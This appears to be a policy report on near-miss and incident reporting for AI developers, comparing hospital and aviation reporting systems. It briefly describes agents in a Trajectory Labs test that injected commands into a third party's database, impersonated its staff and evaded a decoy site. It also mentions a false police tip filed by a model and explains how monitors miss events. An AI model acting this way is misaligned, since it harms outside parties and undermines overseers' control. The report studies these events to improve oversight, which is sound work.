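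Developers must also keep logs until someone has a reason to look at them. Anthropic could find its January break-in in August because it had kept the transcripts, which a 90-day deletion policy would have erased. That summer, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued logging guidance for federal agencies that focused on whether they could use their logs during an attack. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) recommends it to other organisations too. The main argument against keeping everything is privacy, because transcripts contain what users typed. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from data that companies had tried to anonymise.

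Large developers use automated monitors in layers. Fast classifiers check a model's inputs and outputs as it runs. Slower, more thorough ones examine whatever the fast classifiers flag, and other monitors periodically search stored logs for patterns that no single conversation would reveal. Making any layer more sensitive also produces more false alarms.

**Human review.** A person then has to decide what an alert means. At OpenAI in June, the monitor correctly raised an alert, but the on-call staff who read it did not see how serious it was.

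People outside the company notice some of what its monitors miss. The best figures come from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People such as engineers and customers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. False alarms from monitors were also more common in the generative AI services, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

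Chen and colleagues give two explanations. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of software. One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. A call that returns a fluent but wrong answer does not count as a failure, so it is often a user who notices the error and complains.

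These were reliability problems, such as slow responses and failed deployments, not safety near misses. They come from a single company and predate the practice of using one model to read another's transcripts, as well as most of today's long-running agents. The study can show who noticed the incidents but, unlike the hospital studies, it can't show how many went unnoticed, because Microsoft's database contains only incidents that a person or a monitor detected.

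Outsiders have also helped reveal recent AI incidents. GovAI notes that the public learned of them only through independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own disclosures. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that soon after the Hugging Face breach, other developers found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. But outsiders are much less useful for detecting near misses than for detecting harm, because someone like the customer whose table was restored from the backup has nothing to complain about.

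### How to measure what the monitors miss

The hospital inspectors found 299 harm events among 770 patients because harm in hospitals is common. The same method fails when events are very rare. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts found four break-ins, or one for every 120 million. If each break-in had occupied a single transcript, a reviewer who read 10,000 transcripts at random would have had about a one in 12,000 chance of seeing any of them.

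An easier check is to stage events. An employee could plant 50 harmless imitations of dangerous actions in a week's logs without telling whoever runs the monitors. If the monitors catch 35 and reviewers correctly recognise 28 of those, the share noticed is 0.7 and the share of those recognised is 0.8, so the developer misses 44% of such events before anyone decides whether to report. This measures only the kinds of event that the employee thought of, and real agents have done things that their developers did not foresee. It is still much better than having no estimate, and a team of ten can do it.

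### What a small team lacks

Volume is less of a problem for small developers than it may seem. A hypothetical company whose agents complete 50,000 tasks a week would get 1,000 alerts if its first scan flagged 2% of tasks, about the same share as Anthropic's did. At three minutes each, a person would need 50 hours a week to read them. A model can do most of that reading, and because the cost depends on the number of tasks, a company with few customers pays little.

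The costs that don't shrink with the company are harder for small developers to meet. Someone has to build the monitors and keep them current as the product changes. A week has 168 hours, so watching the alerts continuously would take five people working 40 hours each, with little time to spare for holidays and illness. That is half the staff of a ten-person developer. Most small teams will have one engineer on call instead, and some will have no one.

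A recent case shows how one person's absence can weaken oversight at a small firm. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in October by Trajectory Labs, a small firm that evaluates AI models. It gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of the research group Epoch AI for benchmark answers that did not exist. They tried to inject commands into its database and posed as Epoch staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the real one. Nobody was harmed. Trajectory said its failures included a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. At a large company, somebody else would probably have taken over the manager's alerts.

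A small team may also have poor logs. Storage costs money, and business customers may insist that the team delete their data quickly. If the agent runs inside a customer's systems, the customer may hold the only record of what it did.

The publisher of an open-weight model is in a worse position, whatever its size, because it has no logs of what downloaded copies do. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models, running locally, to power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. A publisher could not switch the model off even if somebody reported the worm. It can learn from any hosted version it runs, and it can give users an address for reports. The company that runs a downloaded copy can log everything the model does. A duty to monitor use is therefore reasonable for that company but mostly futile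 for the publisher.

### What ten people could do

The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are the closest thing American developers have to a federal checklist. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. In its press release, NSA (2026) urges all organisations using these systems to adopt the practices. A small company that builds an agent on somebody else's model could reasonably be unsure whether the agencies meant the practices for it.

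The table lists the ten practices, with a judgement on whether a developer of ten people could follow each.

| Stage | Practice | Feasible for ten people? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Mostly | Testing the controls against capable agents |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Partly | Paying outside auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Partly | Nights, weekends and absences |
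| Detect | 4. Validating and securing monitors | Partly | The builder of a monitor often also tests it |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, retaining and analysing evidence | Partly | Analysis of a complicated break-in |
| Respond | 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Yes | Copies that customers run themselves |
| Recover | 7. Checking containment before resuming | Partly | Pressure to restart the product |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Yes | Knowing whom the agent affected |
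| Report | 9. Notifying government | Yes | Deciding which events qualify |
| Report | 10. Sharing information publicly | Yes | Losing customers |

An engineer can put much of the first practice in place within a few days by changing settings. The agencies advise developers to give agents access only to what the task needs, restrict them to a list of approved network addresses, and send that traffic through a monitored gateway. They also advise stating the limits of the task in the instructions. Anthropic's false police tip shows why this is useful, since nobody had told the model not to submit forms.

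The most useful item for a small team is probably a control policy with automated enforcement, in which the developer decides in advance what should happen in defined situations and software carries it out. If no one is on duty overnight, an alert about an agent on a forbidden network will wait until morning, whereas an automatic rule can stop the agent at once and save the logs. False alarms will sometimes interrupt customers, but automatic enforcement still seems worthwhile for agents that can move money or delete data.

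The second practice is to set criteria and severity scores that cover near misses as well as incidents, run drills, and provide a way for outsiders to report problems. Ten people can agree on a page of criteria in an afternoon and set up a reporting address in an hour. A drill could be a morning when the engineer who usually handles alerts is unavailable, which would expose the kind of gap that Trajectory had. Outside auditors are the expensive part, so small developers might do better to share one.

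Evidence is harder for a small team, which can keep six or twelve months of agent logs but may have nobody who can reconstruct what an agent did across several systems. Federal help on this is still to come. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists monitoring, evidence collection and resources for developers' readiness among its areas for future work. Large companies are meanwhile raising their own standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). A team of ten could not produce documentation on that scale, and if it only runs a finished model, it has no such training to document.

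Reporting takes the least staff time of these practices. Once the facts are clear, a developer can write to an affected company or a government office in a few hours. Trajectory and Epoch both published accounts of their incident, although no regulator had required it. For a small developer, deciding to admit the event is harder than reporting it, because one worried customer may account for a large share of its revenue.

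## Why people who notice a near miss stay silent

A nurse counts the sponges at the end of an operation and comes up one short. The team searches, finds the sponge under a drape and finishes safely. The nurse knows this was a near miss but still has to decide whether to report it. The form will take fifteen minutes at the end of a long shift. The report may embarrass the surgeon, whom the nurse will work with again tomorrow, or it may end up in the nurse's own personnel file. If nothing came of the last three reports, the nurse has little reason to spend the time or take these risks.

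Roughly, a person reports when:

**chance of a change × value of the change > effort + expected punishment + damage to working relationships**

Silence about a near miss that nobody else saw costs the witness nothing, so even a small cost of reporting can be decisive.

### What staff expect to happen

Whether nurses report depends mainly on how they expect superiors, colleagues and patients to react, according to a review of 42 studies described in AONL's *Nurses fearing retaliation don’t report medication errors, near misses*. Many American hospital staff expect a bad reaction. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (2022) reports results from a 2021 survey of 191,977 staff at 320 hospitals. More than 45% thought their mistakes counted against them, and 49% thought a report led managers to write up the person instead of the problem. More than 59% worried that their mistakes stayed in their personnel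 file.

The effort of reporting also discourages people. The review *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* describes focus groups with 52 staff at an English mental health trust, where time was the biggest barrier to reporting. Staff also resented retyping information that other hospital systems already held.

Some people stay silent because they expect nothing to change. *Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals*, a survey of 291 staff at an Ethiopian hospital, found that the odds of reporting were about 70% lower among those who saw a lack of feedback. The odds were lower by about the same amount among those who feared a legal penalty. The sample was small, and the true reduction for feedback could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 89%.

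The effects of loyalty and social standing are harder to measure. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of earlier research, includes interviews in which Iranian hospital staff described a natural inclination to cover up errors to protect their social status. Other people talk about an error but don't file a report. *The co-design, implementation and evaluation of a serious board game* tested a game meant to teach junior doctors to report. At one of its two hospitals, the game made no measurable difference to reporting, and almost three quarters of participants said they discussed concerns informally. An informal conversation may fix the immediate problem, but staff on other wards don't learn from it.

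### A survey of 2,200 operating-room nurses

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured many of these motives together in *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*. They surveyed operating-room nurses at a 4,200-bed hospital in Nanchong, China, between February and May 2026. Of 2,612 eligible nurses, 2,281 replied, and the analysis covers 2,200. Of these, 1,551 (70.5%) had seen at least one near miss in the previous 12 months, most often a wrong count of sponges, needles or instruments. Only 478 of those 1,551 (30.8%) had formally reported one.

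The 30.8% is a share of nurses, not of near misses, so a nurse who saw eight and reported one counts as a reporter. Li and colleagues don't give the share of near misses reported because the nurses answered in bands, such as "2–5", but the bands are enough to calculate an upper limit. By their own answers, the nurses saw near misses at least 4,588 times and made at most 1,693 reports, so no more than 37% of sightings led to a report. The true share is probably well below that, since the calculation assumes that every nurse saw as few near misses and reported as many as the bands allow.

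Of all 2,200 nurses, 63% agreed that fear of blame kept them from reporting, 57% cited lack of time, 56% feared damage to working relationships, and 28% found the definition of a near miss unclear. Only 33% felt comfortable questioning a surgeon. Yet 65% believed that reporting prevents future harm.

Li and colleagues then compared nurses who had reported a near miss with those who had seen one and not reported it. The table shows how the odds of reporting changed with each factor, after adjusting for the others and for variables such as working hours and experience. An odds ratio above 1 means that nurses who scored higher on that factor were more likely to have reported. For each of the four questions that make up the first index, the researchers ran a separate calculation using that question in place of the index.

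| Factor | Nurses who agreed | Odds ratio per standard deviation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the reporting system works (index) | – | 2.19 | 1.84–2.60 |
| "I receive feedback" | 23% | 1.94 | 1.67–2.25 |
| "Reporting prevents future harm" | 65% | 1.78 | 1.53–2.07 |
| "The reporting process is easy" | 36% | 1.71 | 1.48–1.98 |
| "I know how to report" | 59% | 1.61 | 1.39–1.87 |
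| Barriers to reporting (index) | – | 0.67 | 0.57–0.79 |
| Willingness to speak up (index) | – | 0.98 | 0.81–1.19 |
| Safety climate (index) | – | 0.84 | 0.70–1.01 |

Compared with a nurse who had the average 30.8% chance of having reported, a nurse who scored one standard deviation higher on the reporting system had about a 49% chance, and one who scored one standard deviation higher on barriers had about a 23% chance.

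Before adjustment, nurses who felt able to speak up had higher odds of reporting (odds ratio 1.62). The association disappeared after adjustment because these nurses also tended to think well of the reporting system and to see fewer barriers. The survey can't separate these factors, so the table doesn't show that willingness to speak up makes no difference. More than half the nurses cited lack of time as a barrier, but neither time pressure nor staffing had a clear association with reporting after adjustment.

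These findings are only correlations, because the nurses answered every question at one sitting. Feedback may have encouraged them to report, or they may have received feedback because they had reported. Feedback has the highest odds ratio of the four questions, but it is also the one where cause and effect are hardest to separate. Knowing how to report and finding it easy depend less on having reported before, so they are safer to act on. Nurses who like the hospital may also rate everything highly and remember reporting more often. The nurses were recalling a whole year at one hospital, and nobody checked their answers against the hospital's own reports.

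### Edmondson's eight hospital units

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) found higher rates of detected drug errors in better-led hospital units, the opposite of what Amy Edmondson, a researcher on organisational behaviour, had expected. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors in eight units chosen at random from two teaching hospitals. They read patients' charts, visited the units and collected confidential reports. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists returned a survey about their unit.

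Units with higher error rates had better-rated leaders. The correlation was 0.74 with how well the nurse manager coached staff and 0.74 with how well the manager set direction. It was 0.76 with staff's opinion of their unit's performance and 0.74 with the quality of working relationships. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.)

Edmondson argues that staff in the better-led units were more willing to reveal errors, not that they made more. This fits especially well with the finding that errors investigators knew about only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, compared with 0.31 for errors they also found in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates for all but one unit. Harmful drug reactions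 that involved no human error were unrelated to leadership, which counts against the idea that the better-led units simply gave more drugs or had sicker patients.

But the direct measure of willingness to report correlated at only 0.55 with the error rate, and with eight units that could easily be chance. Edmondson also accepts that the study can't separate errors made from errors detected. The paper is good evidence that a high count can come from a well-run unit, but much weaker evidence that a better manager would raise reporting in a badly run one.

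Edmondson later told Harvard Magazine (*Secret Errors Kill*) that this openness is a trait of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than whole organisations. By that account, a developer with 5,000 staff contains hundreds of groups, some open and some fearful, while a developer with eight staff is a single group whose founder can make it open or fearful.

### Attempts to raise reporting

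Few good trials or before-and-after studies have tested whether changing how managers treat errors leads to more reports. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published since 2021. None followed staff over time to see how their organisation's response affected later reporting. *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care* (Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues, 2022) found only four studies of new reporting systems rigorous enough to include. Two showed an improvement and two did not, and the review draws no conclusion for practice.

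The most direct test of just culture comes from an 800-bed hospital in Cairo. In *From blame to learning*, Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) gave 70 head nurses eight training sessions over a month and surveyed 400 staff nurses before and after. The average frequency of reporting rose from 1.45 to 2.30 on a scale from 1 (never) to 3 (always). A score for staying silent, on a scale from 9 to 45, fell from 31.8 to 19.7.

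These are very large changes for 12 to 16 hours of teaching that the staff nurses did not attend. The study had no control group, and the nurses described their own behaviour soon after their managers had learned that reporting was good. The hospital's count of reports would have been a better measure. The paper's breakdown of knowledge levels also accounts for only 50 of the 70 head nurses.

*Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety* used a hospital's own count of reports. Residents (doctors in specialist training) filed 44 reports in the eight months after a safety course for them began, up from 19 in the eight months before. The increase lasted at least another eight months. Residents in a control group described no change in their reporting. Yet the residents who took the course were no more likely than before to say they intended to report, and it is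 unclear which part of the course made the difference. Even after the increase, there was only about one report for every three residents.

Reporting has also risen where staff could report more easily and heard what happened after a report. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* describes emergency departments that introduced a new form and presented anonymised cases to staff each month. Reports rose from 81 in 2009 to 561 in 2012. The study had no comparison group, and the departments made several changes at once, so it can't show which change worked.

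Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025) are running a stronger test, described in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*. They developed a programme in which nurses help choose one kind of medication error, report it for a set period and then hear what managers plan to do about it. They have randomly assigned 20 nursing units at a Los Angeles hospital to the programme or to usual practice.

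Adopting just culture as a policy seems to achieve little by itself. Edwards (2018) surveyed 270 American hospitals for *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*. The vast majority had adopted the policy, but they reported no improvement in whether staff could admit errors without punishment. This too is only a correlation, and hospitals with the worst blame cultures may have had the most reason to adopt the policy.

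### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, gave a patient the wrong drug, and the patient died. Vaught reported the error promptly, and the hospital fired her eight days later. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult, and she later received three years' probation. KFF Health News called such prosecutions exceedingly rare. Nursing organisations, including AACN (2022), predicted that the verdict would make nurses less honest about errors.

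The best evidence for that prediction is a small interview study. *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and Sedney, 2024) reports interviews with eight nurses at one hospital in the months after the verdict. The nurses expected colleagues to report less or to play down their errors. Several described managers disciplining or threatening them over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if the nurses had kept quiet. Someone who witnesses a near miss is in the same position. But the study didn't count reports before or after the verdict, so it can show that nurses were afraid but not that reporting fell.

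National surveys don't supply the missing evidence. AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores* reports that 64% of staff said in 2024 that leaders treated them fairly after mistakes and emphasised learning. The 2021 survey covered a different set of hospitals and worded its questions about punishment differently, so comparing the two results would mean little.

Japanese prosecutors brought criminal cases over fatal medical errors between 1998 and 2008, yet doctors' reports of patient deaths to the police rose by about 19 a year over the same period (Starkey and Maeda, *Doctor as criminal*, 2010). Doctors who expected an investigation anyway may have thought it safer to report first. That reason does not apply to a near miss, because staying silent may prevent any investigation.

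### Who draws the line in a just culture

Just culture sorts conduct into three kinds. Human error is a slip or an honest mistake, such as an engineer typing the wrong address and connecting a test agent to a live system. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut whose danger the person doesn't see or has come to think acceptable, such as skipping a second review because the whole team skips it on Fridays. Recklessness is knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, such as seeing an agent attack another company and switching off the monitor so that the test can finish.

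Managers are supposed to respond to an error by fixing the system, and to a shortcut by coaching the person and removing the reason for it. They should punish only recklessness or intent. The outcome should not affect how they classify the act, so the engineer who typed the wrong address deserves the same treatment whether the agent did nothing or destroyed a database. Near misses are a good test of whether managers mean what they say, because there is no harm to make them angry.

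The categories are clearly defined, but people disagree about how to apply them to real cases. Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide. *The call to decriminalize medication errors* reports that they alleged ten errors, including ignoring a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. ECRI's *Criminalization of human error and a guilty verdict* reports that the jury chose the lesser charge of negligence. Tennessee's nursing board first found no violation and later revoked Vaught's licence. Some of the nurses whom Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed said that clinical care required overriding the medicine cabinet's controls, as Vaught had done, every day. By their account, that part of her conduct was a normal shortcut.

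The usual objection to just culture is that managers decide which category applies and have a stake in the answer. A manager who set an impossible deadline has a reason to call the resulting shortcut reckless. Managers also seem to overestimate their own fairness. Physician's Weekly, discussing Edwards's study, reports that managers rate their hospital's response to error about 20% more favourably than staff do.

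Somebody has to judge whether a person should be punished, since a rule against all punishment would protect an engineer who switched off a monitor. But the judge doesn't have to be the person's own manager. A large developer can give the decision to a panel from other teams. In a team of eight, the founder may have set the deadline and approved the shortcut under review. Such a team could agree in advance that an outside adviser will decide, and that nobody will lose their job over an event they reported themselves unless the adviser finds recklessness.

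### When the firm decides too

Vaught reported her error, and the hospital told the state board that licenses nurses. But according to GoodRx, it did not make the legally required report to state or federal authorities. *The call to decriminalize medication errors* describes how an anonymous whistleblower's report in 2018 led to a federal investigation. Vaught's own report was not enough, because the hospital also had to decide to report the error.

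Hospital evidence applies fairly well to how employees at an AI developer decide whether to report a near miss. An engineer has no licence to lose, and may find another job more easily than a nurse. But many engineers own shares in their employer, so a damaging disclosure can cost them money even if nobody blames them. Developers can also make reporting easier and less awkward in ways that hospitals often can't. If a monitor's alert automatically opens a report with the logs attached, the engineer only has to add an explanation, and nobody has to inform on a colleague.

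A firm's reasons for staying silent differ from those of the person who noticed the near miss. If it discloses a near miss, customers may leave, investors may lower their valuation and regulators may ask questions. Rivals can learn from the report for free and use it in their sales pitches. Given Edmondson's results, customers who compare firms by the number of near misses they disclose could also mistakenly avoid the firm that looks hardest for problems.

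Take a small company whose agent nearly wiped a customer's live database. Suppose disclosure carries a 10% chance of losing a $2 million contract, while silence carries a 2% chance that the event comes out later and costs the company $5 million:

Disclosure: 0.10 × $2 million = $200,000

Silence: 0.02 × $5 million = $100,000

In this invented example, the company saves $100,000 on average by keeping quiet. A $1 million fine for failing to report would add only $20,000 to the expected cost of silence, because the chance of discovery is just 2%. Doubling that chance to 4% as well would raise the expected cost to 0.04 × $6 million = $240,000, making disclosure cheaper. The example shows why a fine alone does little to encourage reporting of events that leave no victim. Letting staff go safely to a regulator may do more, because it raises the chance of discovery.

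Large developers face a different risk. They can survive the loss of almost any one customer, but their disclosures make national news.

### Why anonymity fails in small groups

Anonymity can protect an employee who reports a near miss from punishment, but how well it does so depends on how many people could have written the report. A manager has almost no chance of guessing which of 5,000 staff wrote a report. But if it came from a team of eight and only three had access to the logs, a random guess has a one in three chance of being right.

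Details in a report quickly narrow down who could have written it. A fact that is true of half the possible authors, such as working in a particular office, cuts the group in half. Singling out one person among 5,000 takes 13 such facts, but singling out one among eight takes only three, and a useful account of a near miss easily contains that many. Even at a large company, a report that mentions a night shift, a particular test and a certain kind of access may leave only two or three possible authors.

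Removing details from a report protects its author but can make the report useless. "An agent exceeded its permissions" is safe to publish, but readers would learn almost nothing from it. Confidential reporting avoids part of this problem, because the recipient can read the full account and publish only the general lesson. The recipient could also wait until several companies have reported similar events and describe them together. If thirty companies of eight people were grouped this way, each author would be one of 240 people, although customers may still recognise an unusual product.

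The same arithmetic applies to firms. If only four companies could have run the kind of test a report describes, two facts are enough to identify the company that ran it, even if the recipient has removed its name. The other three know they didn't write the report, so each starts with only three candidates. Specialists who follow the industry may be able to identify the company from a single detail about how the model behaved.

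Anonymity is not always necessary, however. *Improved incident reporting* describes an emergency department where reporting rose after it introduced a review process in which reports were not anonymous but staff faced no punishment. There was no comparison department, but the result suggests that people will report under their own names if they trust how their reports will be handled. An employee whose own company is hiding something still needs a way to report anonymously. A frontier developer reporting on itself can seldom expect to stay anonymous once details are public, so its willingness to report will depend more on what others may do with the information.

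## Legal protection for those who report

A founder's promise not to punish anyone over a near miss does not bind people outside the company. Once a report reaches a government office, the regulator may fine the company over it, and a customer's lawyer or a journalist may demand a copy. Four kinds of legal protection address these risks. People often confuse them, but a law may provide one without the other three.

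| Protection | Protects | Against | Leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited immunity | The person or company that reports | Punishment by the regulator that made the promise | Lawsuits, prosecution, bad publicity |
| Privilege | Whoever wrote or holds the report | Opponents in court, and sometimes regulators | Original records and what witnesses remember |
| Public-records exemption | Anyone the report could embarrass | Journalists, rivals and others who ask the government for it | Court orders, and sharing between agencies |
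| Protection from retaliation | The employee who reports | The employer | The company itself |

Suppose a company's agent nearly deletes a hospital's patient records, and an engineer persuades the company to tell a regulator. If the law offers only limited immunity, the regulator won't fine the company, but the hospital can still sue and use the report as evidence. A privilege would keep the report out of court. A public-records exemption would stop a journalist from getting the regulator's copy, though the hospital's lawyers could still demand the company's copy. None of these protects the engineer from being fired for speaking up. A law against retaliation would, but it gives the company no reason to report.

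### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Everyone on board died. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

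The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and handed it to NASA the next year. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules, which work like this:

1. Anyone may report a danger or a possible one. Most reports come from pilots, but controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators also send them.
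2. NASA screens each report. It passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to ask for details.
4. NASA stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name with the time, and returns it as a receipt. It keeps no copy, and it deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved.
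5. If the FAA learns of the same event from another source, it may investigate and find that the reporter broke a rule. The reporter then produces the strip, and the FAA imposes no fine and doesn't suspend their licence.

A report is confidential for a short time and then anonymous. Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a legal history of the programme, that analysts tried to call back about 16% of reporters in 1979 and reached 70% of those they tried.

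The FAA promises not to ask NASA for a report or use one to punish anyone, with the same exceptions for crimes and accidents. It also promises to waive the penalty when it learns of the violation from someone else, such as a controller who saw a pilot stray off course. Without this waiver, a pilot whose mistake had witnesses would gain little by reporting it.

The waiver has four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified. The FAA must not have found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years. And the person must prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date they knew or should have known about it. Since the finding of a violation still stands, a pilot who relies on the waiver can't normally use it again for five years.

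The FAA's circular offers no privilege in lawsuits and doesn't forbid an airline to discipline a pilot. The pilot still has some protection in both cases because NASA no longer knows who wrote the report. According to its summary of the rules, NASA also bars its analysts from holding jobs with the FAA or an airline. The circular records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

### Whether immunity brings in more reports

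The programme received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to a NASA briefing. Supporters in the 1970s gave the immunity much of the credit for the programme's success, but the history does not clearly support that view.

Reports to the aviation programme rose about tenfold when NASA took it over from the FAA in 1976. Eisenbraun presents this as apparent support for immunity, but it is better evidence for the value of a trusted recipient. The FAA had already offered to waive punishment when it ran the programme in 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed that version because they distrusted the FAA, which they believed had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near collisions. The more obvious change in 1976 was that NASA received the reports. By then the FAA had also won over the main pilots' and controllers' organisations, partly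 by agreeing to keep the names of airlines and aircraft models out of the database.

Better evidence for immunity comes from an older FAA programme on near collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971. After the FAA withdrew immunity, reports fell so far that the agency abandoned the programme. But Eisenbraun gives no figures for the fall, and the same distrust of the FAA may have contributed to it.

In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver in the NASA programme and settled for narrowing it, so that a report protected only the person who sent it rather than everyone involved in the event. The number of reports kept growing over the following decades, so a narrow waiver is evidently enough to sustain a reporting system. The growth is partly misleading, though, because the new rule gave a captain, a co-pilot and a controller each a reason to report the same event, as Eisenbraun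 predicted, and because air traffic has also grown.

Only about 3% of reports in the late 1970s concerned matters the FAA was trying to enforce. Most people may have been willing to report without immunity. Or they may have been unsure whether the FAA would treat an event as a violation, and reported it in case they needed immunity. Bond complained that one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation, which suggests that the airline saw reporting as a precaution.

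Denmark is a rare case in which only one protection changed. In 1997 its freedom-of-information law forced the aviation authority to disclose the contents of its reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 figure, according to the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). Pilots had no immunity before or after, so the loss of secrecy is the most likely cause. There was no comparison group, and figures for two years in a small country could differ for other reasons, but halving is a large change.

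In 2001 the Danish parliament passed a law, described in SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), that requires aviation staff to report certain events or risk a fine. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the case involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law also exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests and makes leaking them an offence. An employer may still retrain a controller or move them to other work, but not as a punishment.

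Reports of flight incidents then rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that its aviation authority presented to an international conference. The paper doesn't give the year of the baseline. If reports had stayed at half their 1996 level until the law passed, the rise would have brought them back to:

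0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875

That is about 88% of the 1996 level. Much of the apparent success could therefore be a recovery from the disclosures of 1997. The duty, the secrecy and the immunity also began together, so the figure can't show what each contributed.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of immunity from the effects of other changes made at the same time, such as easier forms, publicity or a new recipient for the reports. A regulator could test the effect of immunity by offering every company the same form and the same secrecy, but giving only half of them immunity for the first year.

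### Hospital laws in the United States

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects safety reports through privilege rather than immunity. A hospital that collects safety information to send to a Patient Safety Organization (PSO) can keep it out of civil lawsuits and most criminal and disciplinary proceedings. A criminal court can obtain the information only after a judge has read it in private and found that it contains evidence of a crime and is not reasonably available elsewhere. The Act also bars hospitals from punishing employees who report in good faith to a PSO, or to the hospital with the intention that it pass the report to a PSO.

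The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, bills or any other original record. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose, the patient's lawyer can get the medication chart and question the nurse under oath, but can't get the nurse's report to the PSO or the hospital's analysis of why the error happened.

Most court disputes concern documents that serve two purposes. States require hospitals to keep certain incident reports, and a hospital may use the same report for its PSO. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the estate of a woman who had died after spinal surgery in Kentucky asked for a nurse's incident report. The state's Supreme Court held that the privilege did not cover information that state rules required the hospital to record anyway. In *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016), the same court relaxed this rule and let hospitals keep such information inside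 the protected system as long as they also met their duties to the state. If a hospital had not met them, a judge could review the file in private and release what the state should have received.

Florida gives reports less protection. Its voters gave patients a constitutional right in 2004 to see records of adverse medical incidents, and the Florida Supreme Court held in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017) that the federal Act did not override that right. An Illinois appeals court, by contrast, ruled in 2012 that Walgreens could withhold its reports of medication errors even from the state agency that licenses pharmacists. In a state without such a ruling, a hospital lawyer can't promise a nurse that a report will stay out of court. Federal inspectors have found that legal uncertainty deters hospitals from sharing reports.

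The *Clouse* rule seems the best of these because it denies secrecy to a hospital that ignores its legal duty to report.

Pennsylvania goes further and makes near-miss reporting compulsory. It is the only state that requires reports of safety events however minor, according to the *Annual Report* of the Patient Safety Authority, a state agency that studies such events. Pennsylvania's 2002 law calls an event that could have injured a patient but did not an "incident". Hospitals report incidents to the Authority but not to the Department of Health, which licenses hospitals. They must report to both agencies any "serious event", in which a patient was injured and needed further care. The law keeps documents prepared solely for this reporting out of civil lawsuits and forbids retaliation against staff who report.

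Hospitals and other facilities filed 326,672 reports in 2025, 3.6% more than in 2024. *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026) classifies 4.0% of them as serious events and 96.0%, or roughly 314,000, as incidents, which did little or no harm. Compulsory near-miss reporting can therefore produce many reports when the recipient has no power to punish.

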